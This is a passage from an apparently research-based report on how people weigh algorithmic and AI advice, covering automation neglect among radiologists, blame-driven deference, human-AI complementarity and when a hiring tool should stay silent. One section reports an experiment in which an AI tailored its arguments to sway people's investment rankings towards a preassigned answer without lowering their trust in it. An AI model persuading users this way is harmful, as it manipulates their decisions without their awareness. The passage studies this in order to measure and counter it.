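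The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who forecast regularly, relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. People became averse to the model after seeing it err, while participants in the weight-guessing experiment weren't told how accurate the adviser had been.

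*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI to humans. They preferred AI, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need a personal approach. When either condition failed, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. A company might therefore expect managers to accept a tool's analysis of test scores more readily than its assessment of who would fit into a team.

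This pattern comes from comparing different studies. According to MIT Sloan's summary, coders rated each study's setting for how capable the AI would seem and how much the task needed personalisation. Something else about those settings could explain part of the difference. Appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, so a survey may overstate how much they will follow advice.

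Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion to algorithms of 0.21 standard deviations. They report that this aversion depends strongly on context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. A designer cannot safely assume that a tool's users will resist or welcome its advice without measuring their reaction.

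### How radiologists weighed AI predictions

Professionals who use the same tool can respond to it very differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots it flagged, and others accepted almost all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% to 12% by the second year. We can't tell from these rates whether those who rejected more were stubborn or better informed.

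*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how radiologists use AI predictions. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked in four setups: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI used only the X-ray to estimate the probability of each medical condition it could detect. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

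Most radiologists saw different patients under each experimental condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four, at least two weeks apart, and 35 assessed the same 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. For these two groups, the researchers could compare the probabilities a radiologist gave for the same patient with and without the advice. They judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

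Given one patient with a condition and one without, the AI gave the higher probability to the patient with the condition about 85% of the time. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. By the same measure, an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own opinion would have scored 88%.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they put the chance of a condition close to zero. They reduced accuracy when they were in the middle of the range, or when the radiologist, working alone, had been confident that the condition was absent.

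To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues added two weights to Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form:

log(final odds) = b × log(ratio for the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own evidence).

For a person who follows Bayes' rule, b and d are both 1. If b is larger than d, she gives the AI too much weight relative to her own evidence, which the researchers call automation bias. If b is smaller, she shows automation neglect. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, which indicates automation neglect.

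A manager with these weights would misjudge both applicants in the earlier example. She would put A at 65% instead of 43%, but would still be right to hire him. She would put B at 23% instead of 40%, and wrongly reject her.

Some predictions made the radiologists less accurate, which automation neglect cannot explain. A person who weighs her own evidence correctly and good advice too lightly still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The estimate of b depends on what the model assumes about this mistake. Under other assumptions, b was as high as 0.53 but stayed well below d.

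The experiment also gives reasons to doubt some simpler explanations. Paying for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the main cause. Only 16% of those who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate, and all the radiologists had studied 50 example cases with its output before they began. They also revised their probabilities both up and down, whereas fear of missing a disease might have led them only to raise them.

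*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the experiment on beliefs before and after AI advice, also reports automation neglect. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises related work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people with private information weigh AI advice naively.

People who judge their own accuracy well may gain more from advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists, using 15 diagnostic tasks where the main analysis had used two. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Among radiologists who were equally accurate alone, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more. A match one standard deviation closer was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point. The association was weaker or uncertain in several of the paper's checks, and it does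 not show that training people to judge their own accuracy would help them use advice.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that learning or further training could make AI assistance more valuable. Until someone corrects the radiologists' mistakes, the researchers would give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. A less drastic remedy is to tell people when the AI is likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases (also summarised in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*).

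### When going against advice costs extra

A manager may weigh the evidence correctly and still follow bad advice because she fears the consequences of overruling it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a choice between a safe action and a risky one. In the hiring case, rejecting is safe and hiring is risky. Correct decisions cause no loss, and the losses from mistakes are as follows.

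| Mark | Mistake | Company's loss | Loss the manager feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hire" | Rejects a good applicant | c_I | c_I + Δ_I |
| "Hire" | Hires a bad applicant | c_II | c_II |
| "Do not hire" | Rejects a good applicant | c_I | c_I |
| "Do not hire" | Hires a bad applicant | c_II | c_II + Δ_II |

The terms Δ_I and Δ_II are the extra cost of being wrong after going against the advice. They do not change the manager's beliefs about an applicant, only how sure she needs to be. After a "do not hire" mark, she hires only if

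chance that the applicant is bad ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

With the earlier payoffs, c_I is 0.75 and c_II is 0.25. If Δ_II is zero, the limit is 75%, so she hires anyone with at least a 25% chance of being good. If Δ_II is 0.5, the limit falls to 50%. She then rejects applicant A, who has a 43% chance of being good, and the company misses an average gain of about 0.18.

The same penalty can make advice worse than none. Imagine a tool that assigns its marks at random, and an applicant whose interview leaves him with a 40% chance of being good. Without the tool, the manager would hire him. A "do not hire" mark carries no information about him, but it exposes her to blame if she hires him, so she rejects him. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings where the penalties are large and the algorithm has much less information than the person, every rule that gives every case one of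 the two marks does worse than having no algorithm.

They give two possible reasons for the extra cost, one of which is institutional. A manager can more easily defend a disappointing hire if the tool recommended the applicant, and a doctor may fear a malpractice claim after departing from a recommended procedure. Overly cautious mistakes attract less attention, because nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done. Under this explanation, Δ_II is larger than Δ_I.

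The other reason is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the manager compares her result with the one she would have got by following the advice, and weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, then Δ_I = (λ − 1)c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1)c_II. In the hiring case Δ_I is larger than Δ_II, because rejecting a good applicant is a worse error than hiring a bad one. Loss aversion would therefore lead to both too few hires after "do not hire" and too many after "hire", while fear of blame would lead mainly to too few after "do not hire".

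A company could look for this mechanism by comparing applicants to whom managers gave the same probability. If managers are less likely to hire those marked "do not hire" than those with no mark, the mark has changed the managers' threshold for hiring, in addition to any effect on their beliefs.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the designer send the distorting recommendation less often and add a neutral option for uncertain cases. If the algorithm shows risk scores, the designer can withhold those in the middle of the range, where people may treat a score as an instruction even though it gives little information about the best action. A company could also reduce the penalty, for example by reviewing managers' reasoning instead of how each hire turned out.

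Extra deference could improve managers' decisions if they reject too many people from some group out of prejudice, because it would make them more reluctant to overrule "hire" marks.

### Good predictions and wrong beliefs about the algorithm

Even a person who applies Bayes' rule perfectly and bears no extra burdens can be worse off with accurate predictions. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor using a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. This prediction supports opposite decisions, depending on what the doctor believes about the training data. A stronger treatment might help if the model learned from patients who had very little treatment, but palliative care may be kinder if those patients had the strongest treatment available.

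The problem arises with models that predict an outcome without taking the planned treatment as an input. Such a prediction describes what happened to similar patients under past treatment. In the 2-Step Agent model, the doctor first uses the prediction to revise her beliefs about those patients and about how well the treatment works, then uses the revised beliefs to choose a treatment.

In the researchers' simulation, a typical patient lives 4 months without the drug and gains one month per unit of it. Past patients received about 12 units, so the model correctly predicts 16 months. Suppose the doctor initially believes, rightly, that each unit adds a month, but is convinced that past patients received 30 units. She therefore expects the model to predict 34 months. When it predicts 16, she wrongly concludes that each unit adds only (16 − 4) / 30 = 0.4 months.

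The doctor must now choose between a dose of 10 units and one of 20. In the simulation, doctors give the larger dose only if they expect it to add more than five months. She expects it to add four, so she gives the smaller dose. The larger dose would have added ten months, and without the prediction she would have given it.

Predictions can also correct mistakes. When the simulated doctor was wrong only about how well the treatment worked, the prediction brought her belief close to the truth and improved her decisions. Wrong beliefs about past doses could make outcomes worse, while some other wrong beliefs did so only if extreme. Varying the number of patient characteristics in the model from 2 to 32 made almost no difference.

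These results come from simulated data, a simple linear model and a perfectly rational doctor who sees one prediction. They show that the harm is possible, but not how often it occurs in hospitals. They also show that neither better reasoning by the doctor nor more accurate predictions would necessarily prevent it. Nyberg and colleagues recommend fully documenting the training data and properly training users. They also suggest an audit before launch, which involves asking future users what they believe about past treatment, simulating their decisions with and without the model, and correcting the beliefs that lead to harm. The audit assumes that people reason roughly by Bayes' rule, which researchers would first have to check.

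### Arguments tailored to the user

A conversational adviser can also change decisions by choosing which arguments to stress. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug-company shares as long-term investments, having chosen shares for which several rankings were defensible. Each person then discussed the choice with an AI that argued for one of the six possible rankings, and ranked the shares again.

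The researchers independently varied whether the AI matched its manner of speaking to each participant's personality and whether it fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values. Each kind of tailoring applied to half the participants. The underlying evidence, the order of the argument and the recommendation stayed the same.

When the arguments were tailored, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when they were not. Tailoring also about doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the manner of speaking had no reliable effect on rankings. Neither change detectably affected how people rated the AI on seven measures, including correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness.

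The tailored arguments might have helped people see which evidence mattered to them. But the researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to each person's first choice, so its fit with people's needs cannot explain why they moved towards it. Since no ranking was correct, the experiment cannot show whether their decisions became worse.

A company that relied on satisfaction or trust surveys would probably have missed this influence. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring changes in decisions alongside ratings, showing users the AI's goals and its use of personal information, and letting them control personalisation. Disclosure may not be enough, because participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but their decisions still shifted.

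### Signs and remedies

Several of these mechanisms can affect the same person, and overruling advice may not need a remedy. Of the remedies below, experiments support letting people adjust forecasts and warning them about unusual cases. The others are proposals or follow from models.

| Mechanism | Observable sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She has useful private information | Applicants she hires against the advice do well | Leave her free to overrule it |
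| She loses confidence after errors | She uses the algorithm less after seeing it err, even if its record is better than hers | Let her adjust its estimates within limits |
| She thinks the task unsuitable for an algorithm | She resists from the first case, especially where the task seems personal | Show its record on similar cases |
| She gives the advice too little weight | Her probability moves towards the advice, but less than its accuracy warrants | Train her with feedback, and flag unusual cases |
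| She fears being wrong against the advice | At the same stated probability, she hires less often after "do not hire" than after no mark | Reduce the penalty, send that mark less often or allow silence |
| She is wrong about the training data | An accurate prediction makes her belief about a treatment's effect less accurate | Document past treatment, and check users' beliefs before launch |
| Tailored arguments sway her | Her decisions move towards the advice while her ratings of the adviser stay the same | Compare decisions with and without tailoring, and let her turn it off |

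## Checking whether person and algorithm together can beat either alone

The radiologists in the previous section could have beaten the AI by correctly combining its predictions with their own readings, but they combined them badly and gained almost nothing. A designer therefore has to check both that person and algorithm together can beat either alone and that people are likely to achieve this.

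### The average result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is based on a search for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 qualified, and these reported 370 separate results from 106 experiments.

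The table compares the pair with whichever of the two, person or algorithm, did better alone. To pool tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 points lower on average.

| Results included | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
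|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The pair did better than people alone by 0.64. The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and is compatible with no gain, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Managers, judges and doctors who receive a recommendation mostly face decision tasks, which made up about 85% of the results.

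In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. But the pattern could appear even if they were not. Suppose people keep 90% of their own correct answers when the AI is wrong, and accept 60% of the AI's correct answers when their own are wrong. If only the AI is right on 30 cases and only the person on 10, the pair gains 9 cases over the AI alone and loses 12. If only the AI is right on 10 and only the person on 30, the pair gains 6 cases over the person alone and loses 3. People in both situations judge advice equally well, but they stick to their own answers too often, which loses more cases when the AI is stronger.

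The average is a poor forecast for any particular tool, because almost all the variation between results (97.7%) comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Design may explain some of these differences. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments did little to help participants learn, for example by telling them how their decisions turned out. Explanations were associated with a joint gain when participants also got this feedback and a joint loss when they did not. Because this compares different experiments, the feedback may not be the cause.

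### Experiments with newer models

The AI systems in those experiments are old, and few of them could generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better by 0.53 with AI than without it, but person and AI together did worse by 0.35 than the better of the two alone.

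The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so the models studied are likely older than those now in use. In an exploratory analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task.

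Several prominent medical studies compared doctors with a model but did not test the two together. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the comparison took place under simulated conditions, and the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* used written cases from Kenya. Clinicians' answers averaged 2.86 for agreement with medical guidelines, while the models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72.

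These gaps make automation look more attractive, but they do not show how well a hospital's doctors would perform with the same model's advice. The earlier evidence suggests that the advice would help the doctors but that they would still perform worse than the model. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues that evaluations of medical AI should compare doctors alone, the model alone, and doctors using the model, including the effects on patients where relevant.

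An experiment outside medicine did find a joint gain. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a classroom game in which they ordered stock for a shop. Everyone had a standard ordering formula, and in some rounds they also got a recommended order from a language model that used the formula. The scores below measure profit, so higher is better.

| Who decided | Score |
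|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person with the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model with the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from the person | 0.464 |
| Person with the formula and the language model's advice | 0.534 |

People helped most where the model got the situation wrong, for example when it failed to detect a missing delivery. They added nothing on average when they could only offer guidance every few rounds. Since the "person alone" already had the formula's advice, the experiment measures what a language model adds to an existing tool. A stronger model might also close the gap between 0.482 and 0.534.

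An average gain doesn't prove that any individual beat both their own unaided score and the model's. Baek and colleagues showed that some people did, without testing anyone both with and without advice. Suppose the model alone scores 48, and 70% of people with its advice score above 50, compared with 30% of similar people without it. The advice must then have lifted at least 40% of people past 50, which is also above the model's own score. By this reasoning, at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on which of three products they were stocking, did better with the advice than either they or the model would have done alone.

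### Each side must know something the other lacks

The manager and the tool can make better decisions together than either could alone only if each contributes information, or skill in interpreting it, that the other lacks. If the manager already has all the tool's information and uses it well, for example, its advice cannot improve her decisions.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure the AI's contribution as

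value of both sources together − value of the person's information alone,

where "value" is the reduction in expected loss when someone makes the best possible use of the information. This can differ greatly from the value of the AI by itself. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, using independent evidence. After one flag, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. After two, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither flag would ever justify it alone, but together they would. An AI that looks useless in a solo test can therefore be valuable as an aid. The opposite also happens: an AI that summarises the X-ray an expert has already read may be very accurate and still tell her almost nothing.

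### No free lunch

Even when a person and an algorithm have different information, they must work out whose view to trust in each case to do better together than either would alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no general formula can do this from the person's and the algorithm's stated probabilities alone.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, with success measured by the share of correct answers. Each party is calibrated, so when it gives a 70% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" 70% of the time. A fixed rule turns the parties' probabilities into an answer, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following whoever is most confident. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like. They show that every reliable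 rule always follows the same party, except possibly where another party is completely certain.

The invented example below, with 34 applicants, shows why averaging fails. A correct decision means hiring a good applicant or rejecting a bad one. Since only the number of correct decisions counts, everyone hires any applicant whose chance of being good is above 50%.

| Group | Applicants | Manager's estimate | Tool's estimate | In fact | Manager | Tool | Average of the two |
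|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40% | 80% | bad | right | wrong | wrong |
| B | 2 | 40% | 100% | good | wrong | right | right |
| C | 12 | 100% | 80% | good | right | right | right |
| D | 3 | 80% | 40% | bad | wrong | right | wrong |
| E | 2 | 100% | 40% | good | right | wrong | right |
| F | 12 | 80% | 100% | good | right | right | right |
| **Number right** | **34** | | | | **29** | **29** | **28** |

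The manager and the tool are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the tool gives each of the 15 applicants in groups A and C an 80% chance of being good, and 12 of them are. But the manager has doubts about all three of the bad ones. Estimates that are accurate across all cases can be badly wrong across the cases where the other party disagrees, and no one can tell this from the estimates alone.

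The general proof uses the same construction. Wherever a rule goes against one of the parties, Peng and colleagues invent a group of cases in which doing so is a mistake. They add easier cases that keep every party calibrated, then join several such sets so that the rule performs worse than every party.

Certainty is the exception because no further evidence can overturn it. If the manager follows the tool when it gives 0% or 100% and decides the other cases herself, she also gets group B right and finishes with 31. Peng and colleagues compare this arrangement to tennis, where a machine makes the line calls it can make with certainty. The certainty has to be real, since predictions that are 95% certain could be wrong in exactly the cases where the manager would disagree.

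The theorem describes the worst case, so averaging may still work well for a particular company. It also assumes nobody has studied how the two parties' estimates relate to the outcomes. A company that had done so would notice that applicants rated 40% by one party and 80% by the other always turn out badly, and could get all 34 decisions right. Independent errors would help too, but a designer cannot guarantee them when a person and a tool look at the same applicant. The result may not carry over to other measures of success. With squared error, for example, averaging never does worse than the less accurate of the two parties.

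### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half of all applicants are good, and leaving the last job within a year is half as common among good applicants as among bad ones. The odds that an applicant who left that early is good are 1 to 2, a 33% chance. With the payoffs used earlier, the company should hire anyone whose chance is above 25%, so the manager would hire him. The tool uses only the same short stay, so its estimate is also 33%.

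If the manager treats the tool's score as new evidence, she halves the odds again, to 1/4 (a 20% chance), and rejects him. Either party alone would have made the right decision, but together they lose the company an average of 0.08. If the score had come from something she didn't know, such as a poor test result, 20% would have been correct and she should have rejected him. The score looks the same in both situations, so she can respond correctly only if she knows what it is based on.

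Amin and colleagues call this mistake, which the radiologists also made, correlation neglect. They build a model of its effects. In the model, the person and the AI each see some of a large pool of equally informative clues and estimate a quantity, such as how much an employee will produce. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let b be the strength of what everyone knows at the start, h the strength of the person's clues and a the strength of the AI's. If the person counts shared clues twice, the average squared errors are

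person alone: 1 / (b + h)
AI alone: 1 / (b + a)
person with AI: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = b + h + a.

The last term is the penalty for overlap. Even a weak AI helps when λ is below one half, but above one half the AI helps only if its strength exceeds (b + h)(2λ − 1), and a weaker one makes the person perform worse. The table gives the results when b and h are both 1.

| Overlap | AI starts to help the person at strength | AI alone becomes the best option at strength | Range in which the pair is best |
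|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | any | 3.1 | 0 to 3.1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.0 | none |

A person and an AI together can beat either alone only if the AI, as it improves, becomes useful as an aid before it becomes good enough to replace the person. At 80% overlap, it becomes good enough to replace the person first, so the best arrangement switches straight from the person alone to the AI alone.

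In this model, a strong enough AI always does better alone than with a person, but only because the person keeps failing to allow for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. Someone who allowed for it would do at least as well as the AI however good it became, so teaching people which evidence the AI has used could keep the pair ahead for longer as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

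The exact thresholds are less certain than the general pattern, because real clues differ in strength and nobody has yet measured λ across many real tasks. The model also assumes that the person gives the AI's estimate its full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it far too little. Giving it too little weight would reduce the harm from double counting, but would also waste more of the new information in the advice.

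### Which disagreements end well

Campagner and colleagues derive conditions under which a person and an AI together beat either alone, regardless of how people reason. They assume that when the two agree, the final decision follows their shared view. The pair then beats the AI only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it, and beats the person only if the AI is right more often than wrong when the person gives way to it. Together, these conditions guarantee that the pair beats both.

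Every final decision that differs from the AI's either corrects an error or introduces one, so the pair can beat the AI only by correcting more errors than it introduces. The conditions count these outcomes more than they explain them. They usefully separate two ways of failing, but they do not tell a designer how to meet them, and nobody can check them until people have used the advice.

The data come from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below use the counts that Campagner and colleagues report.

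| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Clinicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Clinicians accepted a right answer when they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
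| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

Clinicians and AI together beat either alone in the last three studies, the only ones where clinicians were more accurate than the AI. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. In the other four studies, clinicians kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they rejected between 59% and 84% of the correct advice that could have saved them from a mistake. Campagner and colleagues describe these four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that clinicians did worse than the AI because they rejected good advice. Urging these clinicians to challenge the AI more often would probably have made them less accurate.

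Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, but the two that used a real one, on colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, produced the largest gains. The spinal study used only 12 images, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. Giving a first diagnosis before seeing the advice may also have changed how clinicians used it.

### Whether complementarity is a good goal

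Some researchers doubt that designers should aim for complementarity at all. Campagner and colleagues still treat it as the main objective, but Ferrario and colleagues raise four objections. Three follow from the definition. A pair can be complementary and still perform poorly, nobody can check for complementarity before knowing the outcome, and the definition ignores the size and cost of the gain. The fourth is that the concept explains little, because knowing that people and machines have different information does not show how they combine two opinions into one better decision.

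An overall gain can also hide a loss for some people, for example if a hiring tool helps managers judge most applicants but misleads them about older ones. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) add in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that accuracy doesn't measure whether people keep their skills, whether anyone can trace who was responsible for a decision, or whether the person now approves the algorithm's advice without scrutiny.

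Ferrario and colleagues reply that complementarity is only one kind of evidence that a way of making decisions is reliable. They draw on reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. A patient cannot check a diagnosis that her doctor reached with an AI, but she can ask whether that way of reaching diagnoses is reliable. Evidence that it is includes a record of beating both the doctor alone and the AI alone, sound validation, trained users and monitoring after each software update. On this view complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. For instance, no pair can beat an AI that never errs, but a doctor who always follows such an AI is perfectly reliable.

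They also propose subtracting the cost of working together from the gain:

net gain = min{ L(person), L(algorithm) } − L(pair) − k × cost,

where L is again the error and k is the improvement that an organisation demands for each unit of cost. If a pair makes 20 fewer mistakes than the better party but needs 100 extra hours of staff time, the arrangement is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than five hours. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Combining their views carefully might prevent a few errors, but it would also delay trials. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

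The reply deals well with the objections about cost and everything else accuracy leaves out. It does not make complementarity a better explanation, and Ferrario and colleagues do not claim that it solves the problem. It also helps a patient decide whether to accept a result more directly than it helps a designer decide whether to involve a person at all. A designer who is free to automate still needs to compare the person and algorithm together with the algorithm alone, taking into account costs and the seriousness of errors.

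### A check on past cases

A company can find out a lot from old records before it builds anything. It needs cases for which it knows what the person decided without advice, what the algorithm would have recommended, and which decision was right. The algorithm must not have been trained on these cases, or it will look more accurate than it is.

Selective labels make this difficult in hiring, because the company knows only how the people it hired turned out. It can partly solve this by using the written opinions of a second interviewer who did not have the final say, because it will have hired some applicants whom that interviewer opposed. It still won't know how the applicants it turned away would have done.

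The company then counts who was right. Here are invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager right** | 650 | 100 |
| **Manager wrong** | 200 | 50 |

The manager was right 750 times and the tool 850 times. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 950 times. The largest possible gain over the tool alone is therefore 100, which is the smaller of the two counts of cases where only one of them was right. If that number is close to zero, the company can stop, because no way of choosing between the two opinions will help much.

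Next, the company can work out how often its managers would have to accept the tool's advice to beat it. If they kept their correct answer in 85 of the 100 cases where they alone were right, they would need to accept the advice in at least 116 of the 200 cases where the tool alone was right, or 58%. In the four clinical studies where the person and AI together did worse than the AI alone, that rate was between 16% and 41%. At 40%, the managers would be right 815 times, compared with 750 on their own and 850 for the tool.

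The company also can't achieve the possible gain unless something known at the time of the decision shows whether to trust the manager or the tool. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that complementarity is possible exactly when each party has an advantage on some of the cases. The company can look for such cases by comparing the manager and the tool on different groups, such as career changers and applicants with ordinary careers. It should confirm any difference on a fresh set of cases, because a search through enough groups will always find one where the manager did better by luck. It can also check whether, among applicants with the same score from the tool, those the manager favoured did better. If they did not, the records give no evidence that her interviews add anything to the score.

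The company can check for double counting by listing the tool's inputs and marking the ones managers also see. If managers see most of the inputs, the company could show them which evidence produced each score, or build a score from the inputs they don't see.

All these counts should include the company's payoffs as well as the number of correct decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth keeping even alongside a more accurate AI if she prevents a few very costly errors.

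The size of the likely gain also affects how large a later trial must be to detect it. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) calculated that 35 doctors were needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points. By the same formula, a difference of four points would require about 560 doctors in each group.

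## Working out when to recommend and when to stay silent

If a company has reason to think a manager and a tool could do better together, it must still decide whether the tool should send her "hire", "do not hire" or nothing for each applicant. Sending her the automation benchmark, which assumes managers always obey, can make decisions worse even when the predictions behind it are accurate.

Imagine 100 applicants whose records look alike to the tool. Without the tool, the manager interviews them and decides as follows.

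| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager hires | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Manager rejects | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| **Total** | **62** | **38** | **100** |

Suppose for now that hiring a bad applicant and rejecting a good one are equally bad mistakes. The company gains 1 from a good hire, loses 1 from a bad hire, and gets 0 from a rejection, so hiring is worthwhile when an applicant has at least a 50% chance of being good. Since 62% of these applicants are good, the automation benchmark marks them all "hire".

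The manager would have hired 70 of them anyway, so the mark can change only her 30 rejections. If she reverses them all, the company gains 6 good employees and 24 bad ones, and its total falls from 42 to 24. The tool was right about the group, but she had already picked out most of the good applicants in her interviews. If she instead reverses only 10 rejections, including those of all 6 good applicants, the company gains only 4 bad employees and its total rises to 44.

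### Recommendations as instruments

McLaughlin and Spiess analyse this problem with a statistical tool called an instrumental variable. In a drug trial, researchers can assign patients to take a drug, but some patients won't take it. The assignment is an instrument if it changes who takes the drug and affects patients' health only through that change. Researchers can then use it to estimate the drug's effect on the patients whose behaviour the assignment changed.

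A recommendation can play the same role, because McLaughlin and Spiess already assume in their model that it affects the company's results only through the manager's decision. They call this exclusion.

A trial's researchers usually assign treatment at random, but the tool bases its marks on the applicant's record, so comparisons between marks are valid only among applicants with the same record. The researchers use the instrument to learn about a drug, while the tool's designer is looking for the instrument that leads to the best decisions.

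### The triage effect and the response effect

McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of any rule into two parts:

value of the rule = triage effect + response effect.

The triage effect is the average outcome if managers followed every mark and decided on unmarked applicants as they would without the tool. The response effect is the difference between that average and the actual one. It reflects both the marks managers overrule and any change in how they treat unmarked applicants once the tool is in use.

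| Message to all 100 | What the manager does | Triage effect | Response effect | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Decides as if there were no tool | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| "Hire" | Reverses all 30 rejections | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| "Hire" | Reverses 10 rejections, including all 6 good applicants | 24 | 20 | 44 |

In the last row, the company benefits because the manager ignores most of the advice that conflicts with her own view. If a designer tried to make her follow more of it, the company would lose that benefit.

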